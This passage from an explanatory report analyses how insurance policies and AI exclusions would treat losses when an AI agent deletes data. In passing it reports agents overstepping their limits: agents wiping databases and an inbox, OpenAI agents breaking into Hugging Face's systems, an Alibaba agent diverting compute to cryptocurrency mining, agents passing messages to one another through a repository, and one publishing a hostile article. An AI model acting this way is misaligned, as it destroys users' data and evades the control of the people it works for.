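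For other losses, the insured normally bears a fixed amount, the retention or deductible. Corvus applies either the retention or the waiting period, depending on the kind of cover, while some insurers apply both to lost income. Insurers also limit how long they will pay. Chubb stops paying after 60 days, or sooner if the company could have restored its system with reasonable speed. Zurich and Beazley pay for up to 180 days.

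Restoration cover pays for the work of restoring data, including retyping records from paper, but not for the data's value. If nobody can recover or recreate the data, Zurich, Beazley and Chubb pay only the cost of finding that out. If a year of lecture notes had no surviving copy, for example, the insurer would pay a small amount for the investigation and nothing for the notes.

Insurers may also refuse to cover expenses they did not approve. Alexey Grigorev bought a higher level of AWS support within hours of losing his course database. This was sensible, but under Zurich's form he would normally need the insurer's written consent. Zurich will approve such costs afterwards if the insured could not reasonably have asked first.

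### Computers that the insured does not run

Many companies rent their databases, and these forms treat rented systems very differently. Beazley's main cover applies only to computers that the insured operates and either owns or leases. For a hosted database, the company would need Beazley's separate cover for interruptions at a business it depends on. Beazley could argue that the host's computers never stopped, since they carried out the company's command and kept serving other customers. Even if the company won that argument, the separate cover does not pay for data recovery.

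Corvus has a less obvious gap. Its ordinary interruption cover leaves out systems that a provider operates, and its cover for providers' systems applies only if the error happened at the provider. Neither applies when a company's own employee gives an agent too much access to a hosted database. Corvus also sells system failure cover without that restriction, but it applies only if the policy's schedule lists it.

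Zurich includes outages at firms that provide IT services to the insured under a contract. Chubb expressly includes cloud hosting and data storage, but it covers lost income only after a malicious act, not an accident.

### Whether software can be an insured person

Cyber policies cover the company and people such as directors, employees and some contractors while they are doing its work. Chubb and Beazley refer to "natural person" contractors, and Zurich defines employees as natural persons. Corvus also includes "any agent" acting under the insured's control. In a list with independent contractors and distributors, "agent" plainly means a person or firm that represents another, though an insurer could try to argue that it includes an AI agent.

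The definition of an insured matters mostly for misconduct. Insurers refuse to pay for an insured's own dishonest or malicious acts, but a company usually wants cover against employees who deliberately harm it. Corvus excludes a deliberate act only if a senior manager knew of it or went along with it. Chubb's form counts senior managers' misconduct against the company, except when the manager is a "Rogue Actor", meaning a senior manager who acts outside that role.

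Chubb's exception for rogue employees does not cover an agent that ignores its instructions, because software is not an employee. The company does not need the exception, because if the agent is not an insured, its behaviour is not an insured's misconduct. If the agent is merely the company's tool, a court has to ask what the people using it intended. An insurer that calls the agent a tool in order to attribute the deletion to the company should also have to accept that the company made an honest mistake.

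### A command that worked and a loss that nobody wanted

Fortuity means that an insured loss must be accidental from the insured's point of view. Leung and colleagues list fortuity and the absence of intentional acts among six conditions for insuring a risk. An agent's deletion can look deliberate if a court considers the command, or accidental if it considers the loss.

On the insurer's reading, the deletion was not an accident, because the agent chose to delete the database and its correctly written command did exactly that. A California appeals court reasoned this way in Fire Insurance Exchange v Superior Court (2010), where homeowners had built a house partly on a neighbour's land, wrongly believing they were entitled to. The court held that this was not an accident because they had meant to build the house where they built it. An agent that deletes production data believing it is test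 data has made a similar mistake.

The policyholder's reading focuses on whether the loss was intended. In Harris v Poland (1941), a woman hid her jewellery in a fireplace, forgot about it and lit the fire. She lit it on purpose, but the English court still made the insurer pay. The Texas Supreme Court held in Lamar Homes v Mid-Continent (2007) that a deliberate act performed carelessly is an accident if nobody intended or expected its effect. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a doorman who had killed a man with a deliberate neck hold. It held that an exclusion for "deliberate acts" required an intention to injure, and that recklessness was not enough.

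The policyholder has the better case, partly because the California homeowners were the insured and made the decision themselves, whereas here a program chose the command. In Liberty Surplus v Ledesma & Meyer (2018), California's Supreme Court held that an employer's careless supervision could be an accident even though the employee had deliberately abused a child. If an employee's intention does not automatically count as the employer's, a program's choice of command should not automatically count as the policyholder's.

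Policy wording can matter more than these cases. Beazley and Zurich apply the word "unintentional" to the interruption or outage, which no one at the company intended. Chubb excludes any "fraudulent, criminal, malicious, or intentional act, error or omission" by an insured. Read literally, "intentional" would exclude almost everything people do on a computer. But because it follows three words about wrongdoing, a court could reasonably limit it to intended harm.

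The insurer has a stronger case when a person approved the destruction. Grigorev let his agent run a command that removes everything on a list, although he did not know what the list contained, but he intended no loss. A deletion is harder to call accidental when the instruction itself required it, as in the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, where the agent had to remove everything not on a list. If a manager gives that instruction and later regrets losing the old orders, the company has lost what it asked the agent to delete.

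### Ignored warnings and missing backups

Carelessness does not normally bar an insurance claim, since insurance is largely meant to cover the policyholder's own mistakes. Zurich's definition of administrative error includes negligent acts. Neither Zurich's nor Corvus's policy form excludes losses because the policyholder switched off approval prompts or kept poor backups.

A policyholder is more likely to lose coverage for harm it knew was coming than for harm it caused through carelessness. American liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured "expected", which courts often take to mean harm that it knew was practically certain. General reports of agents deleting data do not make a particular deletion expected. But if the same agent has wiped the same database three times in a month and the company reconnects it without changing anything, the insurer has a serious argument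 that the company expected the next deletion.

An act or error from before the policy began can also defeat a claim. Beazley excludes the resulting loss if a senior manager could reasonably have foreseen that a loss might follow. Suppose a chief technology officer learns in May that an agent has an unrestricted token, the company buys insurance in June, and the agent deletes the database in July. The insurer could argue that the loss arose from an error the officer already knew about.

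False answers on the application are probably the greatest risk to a company's cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an American manufacturer, alleging that it had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that falsely claims to keep tested backups out of its agents' reach could lose its cover in the same way. A broker interviewed in Weaver and Sterba's *AI is Changing Cyber Risk* (2025) says underwriters now ask AI users whether they can roll back or disable a system that goes wrong.

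English law gives insurers a more measured remedy. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insured's wrong answer was neither deliberate nor reckless and the true one would only have raised the premium, the insurer may reduce the payment in proportion. An insurer that charged £8,000 but would have charged £10,000 pays 80 per cent of the claim. The Act also limits an insurer's ability to refuse a claim over a broken promise that could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. A company that failed to make a promised backup could argue that the agent would have deleted that copy too, although this would mean admitting that the planned backup was inadequate.

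### Customers' claims

Technology errors-and-omissions insurance is the natural policy for a software company that loses its customers' data. It typically pays for legal defence and compensation, but not for the company's own restoration work or lost income. Cyber policies often leave this risk to errors-and-omissions cover. Zurich, for instance, excludes claims that the insured's software failed to perform its function, unless the failure was also a privacy breach.

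Cover normally requires that the insured committed the act, error or omission. Weaver, a lawyer who represents policyholders, argues that the policy needs to treat an AI tool's output as the company's own act, and reports that stronger policies already do. A policy without such wording may still cover the claim, because the customer will usually also accuse people at the company of poor supervision. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, quotes Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, as thinking that errors-and-omissions cover may extend to some incorrect chatbot answers.

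Insurers often exclude liability that exists only because the insured agreed to it, since they do not want to pay for extravagant promises. Zurich, Corvus and Chubb all have this exclusion in their cyber forms, with an exception for liability that would exist without the contract. The exception helps the insured much less where a court follows Mentis, the New Hampshire case in which the duty to make backups came only from the contract. In England the same company may owe its customer a duty of care alongside its contractual duties, which would preserve its cover. Some technology policies avoid the problem by expressly covering a negligent failure to perform the contracted service.

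Insurers may also refuse to pay for refunds, agreed penalties and the cost of redoing work. If a software company retypes its customers' lost records, its insurer might treat that as redoing work. The company may also have no claim to report if it repairs the damage before any customer demands compensation. It should therefore speak to its insurer before starting repairs.

### What insurers have said in 2026

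Several insurers regard AI as a new cause of familiar losses. QBE told Reuters that AI is "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and that its cyber policies still respond if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Chubb's *Risk Management* page similarly describes AI as a multiplier across existing kinds of insurance. These statements suggest that attacks using AI would still be covered, but a company's own mistake is not the malicious act that Chubb's 2019 form requires.

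Jenny Soubra of Verisk, a firm that supplies insurers with data and standard wording, told Reuters that when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat it as a non-cyber event. Morgan Lewis agrees that such a loss may look more like an operational or professional one. This distinction makes sense for an agent that orders too much stock, but is less convincing for one that takes a system offline, since a system failure clause covers the outage whether or not the agent was working as designed.

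*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND found that the largest group of insurers neither confirms nor excludes cover for AI losses. RAND concluded that this silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a paid or disputed cyber claim over an agent's mistaken deletion. Rosanes (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, noted in August that Hugging Face had disclosed no claim after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Claims may still exist, because insurers rarely publish them and Zurich's form sends disputes to private arbitration in London. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports the insurer's view that confirmed AI losses remain fairly low but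 that many are recorded as cyber, product liability or other claims.

Many of these claims may be decided on evidence before anyone argues about definitions, because the policyholder has to show whether an outsider, an employee or the agent itself started the chain of events. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted a Meta executive's inbox and notes that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes that companies keep enough evidence to show what an agent was allowed to do, which credentials it used and who approved its actions. Morgan Lewis gives similar advice.

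### The three cases

The company in Case 1 would do best with Beazley's form if it runs its own servers, and worst with Chubb's. Under Zurich's, it could recover the income lost after the waiting period but would probably have to argue about personal data to recover the restoration cost. Under Corvus's, it would need to identify an employee whose error caused the outage.

That creates a problem in Case 2, because if the company tells its insurer that an engineer carelessly gave the agent too much access, the clinics may obtain the statement and use it to prove negligence. The company must not mislead its insurer, but it should take legal advice before describing the cause. Its technology errors-and-omissions policy is the best source of money for the clinics' claim. Zurich's cyber liability cover might also apply, because the lost records name the cats' owners and Zurich counts some losses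 of personal information as privacy events.

In Case 3 the company may have no insurance for the stranger's claim. The security events in these four forms concern the systems of the insured or its providers, not the stranger's computer. The stranger is not a customer, so a technology errors-and-omissions policy covers the claim only if it extends to claims by outsiders. The general liability policy excludes lost data.

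The stranger's own cyber insurance is more likely to cover the loss, because the stranger gave nobody permission to enter its systems. Rosanes doubts that an attack by an autonomous agent satisfies wording that requires a human intruder. The stranger can answer that a company ran the agent, and that the company, or the engineer who started the agent, was the unauthorised person under Zurich's definition. Chubb's form would provide less cover for lost income, since an agent that entered by mistake was unauthorised but not malicious.

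## AI exclusions and insurance written for agents

When a company's agent deletes data, the company often has to claim under clauses about outages, careless employees or intruders, because its policy does not mention AI. Insurers and lawyers call the resulting uncertainty silent AI. Leung and colleagues define it as a loss involving AI that falls under a policy whose wording neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes AI.

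Silent cyber is mostly about whether a computer event caused some other loss, such as a fire. Silent AI is harder to sort out because AI may be the cause of a loss, a tool somebody used, or only part of the background. Suppose the booking company loses its database in one of three ways: its agent misreads a task and deletes the database, a resentful employee orders the agent to delete it, or an engineer deletes it with her own faulty script after asking a chatbot about one line. The London property clause LMA5400 excludes the lost data in all three cases because its data exclusion does not depend on how the data was lost. Whether an AI exclusion applies may differ from case to case.

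### Verisk's endorsements

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard AI exclusion, drafted by Verisk's ISO, to their general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces its three versions. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so it does not affect a claim over deleted data. CG 35 08 is for separate policies on a business's products and completed work.

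Insurers worry most that an AI system will repeat the same error many times. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective items before anyone noticed and lead to thousands of claims at once.

CG 40 47 changes little for lost data, because the ISO form already excludes it. The endorsement matters more for physical harm. Suppose the booking company's agent deletes a warning that a dog bites, and the dog bites a nurse, who sues the company. Later editions of the data exclusion make an exception for bodily injury, so the company could still have cover. CG 40 47 has no such exception and would probably take that cover away.

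PropertyCasualty360 says the endorsements clarify that the standard form was never written with AI in mind, but adds that attaching one will generally reduce cover. A company whose policy lacks the endorsement can cite the second statement to argue that it had cover, because an exclusion can only reduce cover that existed. Its insurer would answer that drafters often add wording to avoid arguments. In Merck, however, the trial judge counted it against the insurers that they had left an old exclusion almost unchanged. A court could reason the same way about an insurer that had CG 40 47 available and did not use it.

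### Whether a deletion command counts

Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text or code. An agent's deletion command seems to qualify as content, because it is a short piece of text or code written by a language model. The insurer may not need that argument, because the definition covers any model that can create content, whatever the model was doing when the loss occurred, and the exclusion applies to loss arising out of the system.

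The policyholder's best reply relies on the word "generative". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, distinguishes ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates new content. Choosing to delete a database looks like a decision, and the harness carried it out. The reply is reasonable but unlikely to succeed for an AI agent built on a language model, because the model makes its decisions by writing text. It would work better for a clean-up program that uses machine learning only to predict which files nobody needs.

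Other insurers' definitions could lead to different results. The Insurer (2025) describes one that adds "in order to generate derived synthetic content" to the OECD's broad definition of AI. An agent told to free disk space is not generating synthetic content, so a policyholder would have a much better case for coverage under that wording. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", which is circular and leaves a court to decide what AI is. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* questions whether a policyholder, or even the insurer, can know which automated systems fit such a definition.

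### How far "arising out of" reaches

American courts usually read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal link. In Utica v American Indemnity (2004), the Texas Supreme Court described the test as whether the loss would have happened but for the thing named. This test is easier to satisfy than one of direct cause.

New York's highest court applied a but-for test in Mount Vernon Fire v Creative Housing (1996). A woman assaulted in an apartment building sued the owner for poor security, and the owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. The court held that the policy did not cover the owner, although the complaint was about its own carelessness, because there would have been no claim without the assault. On that reasoning, an AI exclusion would still apply even if the clinics accused the booking company only of keeping its backups within the agent's reach. Gallagher's *What construction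 companies should know*, a broker's alert, similarly warns that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is only one contributing factor.

California law is more favourable to policyholders when an independent cause contributed to the loss. In State Farm v Partridge (1973), a man had filed his pistol's trigger so that it fired too easily, and the gun went off when his car hit a bump, injuring a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car, but the court held that the filed trigger was a separate cause that the policy covered. The booking company could argue that its unrestricted token was a separate cause too. The comparison is partly fair, since a careless employee could also have misused the token, but the token did no harm until the agent used it.

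The but-for test can also help the policyholder. An employee determined to destroy the database could have typed the command himself, so the loss would have happened without the agent. Where the engineer's own script deleted the data, the exclusion should apply only if the faulty line was the one the chatbot suggested.

### Berkley's exclusion

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced a broader exclusion in 2025 for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions, and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (National Law Review, *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*). It also applies to the insured's procedures for AI, its failure to spot AI content from someone else, and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes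 Omnipresent*, 2026).

For Case 2 this exclusion is worse than Verisk's, because errors-and-omissions insurance is the company's best source of money for the clinics. It also applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". If the hosting provider's AI support assistant gave bad advice that delayed the recovery, the insurer could rely on the exclusion even if the company itself used no AI.

The word "alleged" can work against claimants. An insurer's duty to defend depends on the complaint, so if the clinics' lawyers write that an AI agent destroyed the records, they may lose the insurance money that would have paid their clients. A careful lawyer would plead inadequate backups and leave out the agent, although the insurer would probably learn about it anyway.

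### Adoption, regulators and the cyber market

The number of filed exclusions has grown quickly. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. One insurer filing in many states can account for many records, so these figures do not show how many policies contain an exclusion. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to underwriters, warns that insurers may file an exclusion without using it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's endorsements, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would do so immediately, but Testudo sells replacement cover and so has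 an interest in exclusions spreading.

State regulators have accepted the filings but have said little about how insurers should treat customers' AI losses. By spring 2026, more than 20 states and the District of Columbia had adopted a model bulletin on AI from the NAIC, the regulators' association. The bulletin concerns insurers' own use of AI in underwriting and claims, as does a circular that New York's regulator issued in July 2024. Leung and colleagues suggest a disclosure rule modelled on Lloyd's orders that policies state clearly whether they cover cyber loss. No regulator appears to have adopted such a rule by early December 2026. In Britain, the PRA's 2017 statement on silent cyber already covers accidental loss of data, whether or not AI caused it.

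Reports on the cyber insurance market disagree. Reuters reported in August 2026 that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording and adding few exclusions. In *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* (Davis), a broker reports that some insurers have added endorsements confirming cover for attacks that use AI. But Jeziorski (2026), also a broker, says in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems" have entered cyber and errors-and-omissions renewals.

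Both accounts may be accurate, because they describe different risks. An insurer can cover a criminal's use of AI against its customer and exclude mistakes by the customer's own agent. An endorsement about AI attackers therefore gives a company in Case 1 little assurance that its loss is covered.

According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), the insurer AXA XL has publicly named four situations in which AI could cause a loss: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. The list does not include an agent destroying its own user's data, and AXA XL did not specify which policy would cover each situation.

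Cyber underwriters also tend to check the wrong precautions for this risk. Kenneally examined 357 public AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 329 of them no standard cyber control would have helped. Multi-factor authentication verifies who is logging in, but an agent with a valid token passes that check and can still empty the database. She classified the incidents herself and her company sells an alternative, so the exact share is uncertain. The PocketOS deletion fits the pattern she describes.

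### Policies that name AI

Some insurers now sell cover that names AI errors or agent failures. Most of it is liability insurance, which would pay the clinics' claims but not the company's own $100,000 loss.

Armilla, an agency that sells cover backed by Lloyd's insurers, launched its liability policy in April 2025 and raised the available limit to $25 million in January 2026. It advertises cover for "AI Model Error Liability" and "AI Agent Failures", according to Leung and colleagues. The broker in Davis's article says Armilla's product does not cover bodily injury or property damage. If a court follows the Massachusetts ruling and treats lost data as property damage, the clinics' negligence claim becomes stronger, but Armilla could argue that its policy does not cover it.

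The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage for claims over agents' errors, intellectual property infringement and data leaks. It ties the insurance to an audit against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. An audit of permissions and recovery would examine the weaknesses that caused the PocketOS loss, but the certificate applies to the agent as it was on the day of the audit, and the underlying model may change a month later.

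Testudo began insuring companies that use other firms' generative AI in January 2026, and promises no invasive audits. The Big "I" lists among the risks covered financial loss that AI output causes to a third party, and property damage from relying on AI output. Such a policy could help in Case 3, where the company's technology policy might not cover the loss. But Testudo did not plan to insure firms that sell AI products or customise a general model, so a booking company that had built its own agent would probably need another insurer.

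Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, backs performance guarantees that makers of AI systems give their customers. The price depends on how much customers use the system, each guarantee has a limit, and the maker reports results regularly. Payment depends on performance falling below the guaranteed level, so the product suits gradual decline better than a single disaster. If a maker guarantees that its agent completes 99 per cent of tasks correctly, an agent that fails 10 tasks out of 10,000 meets the guarantee, even if one of those failures wiped a database. The company in Case 1 would need a guarantee that specifically covers deletions.

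Coalition, a cyber insurer, announced an endorsement in 2024 that expands the definition of a security failure in its ordinary cyber policy to include one caused by AI. Because cyber policies also pay first-party losses, this could help in Case 1, but the insured company would still have to show that security failed, which is difficult if the agent had a valid credential. AXA XL's cyber endorsement is less relevant to the three cases, since Life Insurance International describes it as meant for businesses that develop their own generative models and worry about poisoned training data.

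Several of these products are surplus-lines policies, which insurers sell outside the ordinary state licensing system. Leung and colleagues note that this can weaken the buyer's protection if the insurer becomes insolvent.

### 55 threats and 26 products

The study by Leung and colleagues, revised in June 2026, compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, then discussed their disagreements. They found a public position for only 461 combinations, of which 243 were promises of cover, 127 were unclear and 91 were exclusions.

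Three of the 55 threats are close to an agent deleting data: misuse of tools, unexpected code execution, and rogue agents. The researchers coded Armilla, AIUC and Coalition as covering all three, Berkley's exclusion as removing cover for all three, and technology errors-and-omissions insurance as unclear on each. They coded Verisk's exclusion as reaching only three other threats. But they counted only what the exclusion's published wording captures directly, and they warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would reach many more.

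The study's main limit is that it records what insurers state publicly and contains no data on paid claims. If an insurer's website named a risk such as hallucination (false output from a model), the researchers counted it as covered without seeing the policy. They call the resulting figures an upper bound. They coded ordinary cyber insurance as covering misuse of tools and unexpected code, but under Chubb's 2019 form, for example, an agent's honest mistake does not trigger payment for lost income.

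The same researchers later compared the coverage insurers promised with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, though none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may therefore be naming the risks that are easiest to price or advertise.

Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few AI models as the hardest problem for insurers. A faulty update to one popular model could make agents at thousands of companies make the same mistake on the same day. None of the 26 products covers the combined loss across insurers' customers. The researchers expect insurers to respond with sublimits (lower limits for one kind of loss) or with exclusions for failures at a provider.

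### Verifiable agent insurance

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, October 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a way for users to recover money without arguing over a policy's wording. The agent's supplier would make promises that a computer can check, such as never calling a deletion tool without the user's prior approval. The supplier would set the compensation for each broken promise and deposit the money on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

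While the agent works, software records every tool call and approval, and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far. A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a claim and pays a deposit. The supplier then has three days to hand over the full record. An independent verifier compares it with the fingerprints and checks whether the agent broke the promise. If it did, or if the supplier withholds or alters the record, the user receives the fixed sum. If the agent kept its promise, the supplier keeps the user's deposit.

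Hua and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs from three existing benchmarks. It detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6 per cent), and wrongly reported a violation in 20 of 298 clean runs. The overall detection rate depends heavily on one benchmark, in which outsiders planted instructions and the method detected 93 per cent of the successful attacks. In the other two benchmarks, which are closer to the three invented cases, agents broke rules without an attacker, and the method detected only 52 of the 282 runs with violations (18 per cent). When the researchers made the agents record approvals and other relevant facts in a structured form, detection rose to 59 per cent in those two benchmarks and 79.8 per cent overall.

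The researchers also reviewed public accounts of nine incidents to see which promises could have applied. In the Replit deletion, the method would have worked if the supplier had listed the database tool as destructive and recorded that nobody had approved its use. The two large mistaken or manipulated payments were also easy to check because a payment has an amount and a recipient.

The method was weakest when an agent used a shell. In July 2026, a subagent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol miswrote a command and erased most of a user's files. A promise could have required approval of that exact command, but the method could not have worked out which files the command would delete. The same gap applied to the deletion of a Meta executive's inbox, if the agent had used a shell, and to an Alibaba agent that diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. In another incident, agents passed messages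 to one another through a software repository. A list of permitted destinations would not have caught them because the repository was on it. No promise fitted the case of an agent that published a hostile article about a software developer, because a fixed rule cannot determine whether an article is defamatory.

Insurance that pays only when an agent fails to ask first, as promised, would also exclude losses from commands the user approved. Grigorev would have received nothing, because he let his agent run the command that destroyed his course platform.

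The scheme is closer to a guarantee backed by a deposit than to insurance, despite its name. It pays the same amount whether the user lost an afternoon of work or $100,000. A user can provoke a violation on purpose and collect, which the researchers accept because they think an agent should keep its promises even then. An ordinary insurer would refuse to pay for a loss the insured had arranged. The scheme's strongest feature may be the signed record, which a company could also use as evidence in an ordinary insurance claim.

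### What different policies would pay

The invented table below applies six policies to the full $250,000 loss in Case 2, which includes the company's own loss from Case 1. The loss consists of $40,000 for restoring the data, $60,000 of lost income and the clinics' $150,000 claim. Each row assumes that the company has only that policy and that the clinics' claim succeeds in full.

| Policy | Assumption | Insurer pays |
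|---|---|---|
| Property, with a small data allowance | A mistaken command is not one of the listed causes | $0 |
| General liability, with the data exclusion | The clinics' whole claim arises from lost data | $0 |
| Cyber, requiring a security failure | The agent's valid credential means that security did not fail | $0 |
| Combined cyber and technology, including system failure | $1 million limit; one $10,000 retention; no waiting period; all three losses covered | $240,000 |
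| The same, with a 10% AI sublimit | The sublimit is 10% of the limit and applies to all AI losses together, after the retention | $100,000 |
| The same, with a full AI exclusion | The exclusion applies to both first-party and third-party losses | $0 |

Changing some of these assumptions could change the result. If a court treated the mistake as a listed cause, the property policy could pay up to $5,000 under the standard ISO allowances. If the insurer subtracted the retention from the sublimit instead of from the loss, the fifth policy would pay $90,000. A company with the sixth policy could buy separate AI liability cover, but it would pay at most the clinics' $150,000, leaving the company's own $100,000 uninsured.

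The sublimit also creates a conflict between the company and its customers. The company's restoration bills usually arrive long before the clinics' claim is settled. If the insurer pays losses in the order they fall due, the company first receives $90,000 for its own loss after the retention. Only $10,000 of the sublimit then remains for the clinics, and the company must pay the other $140,000 itself.
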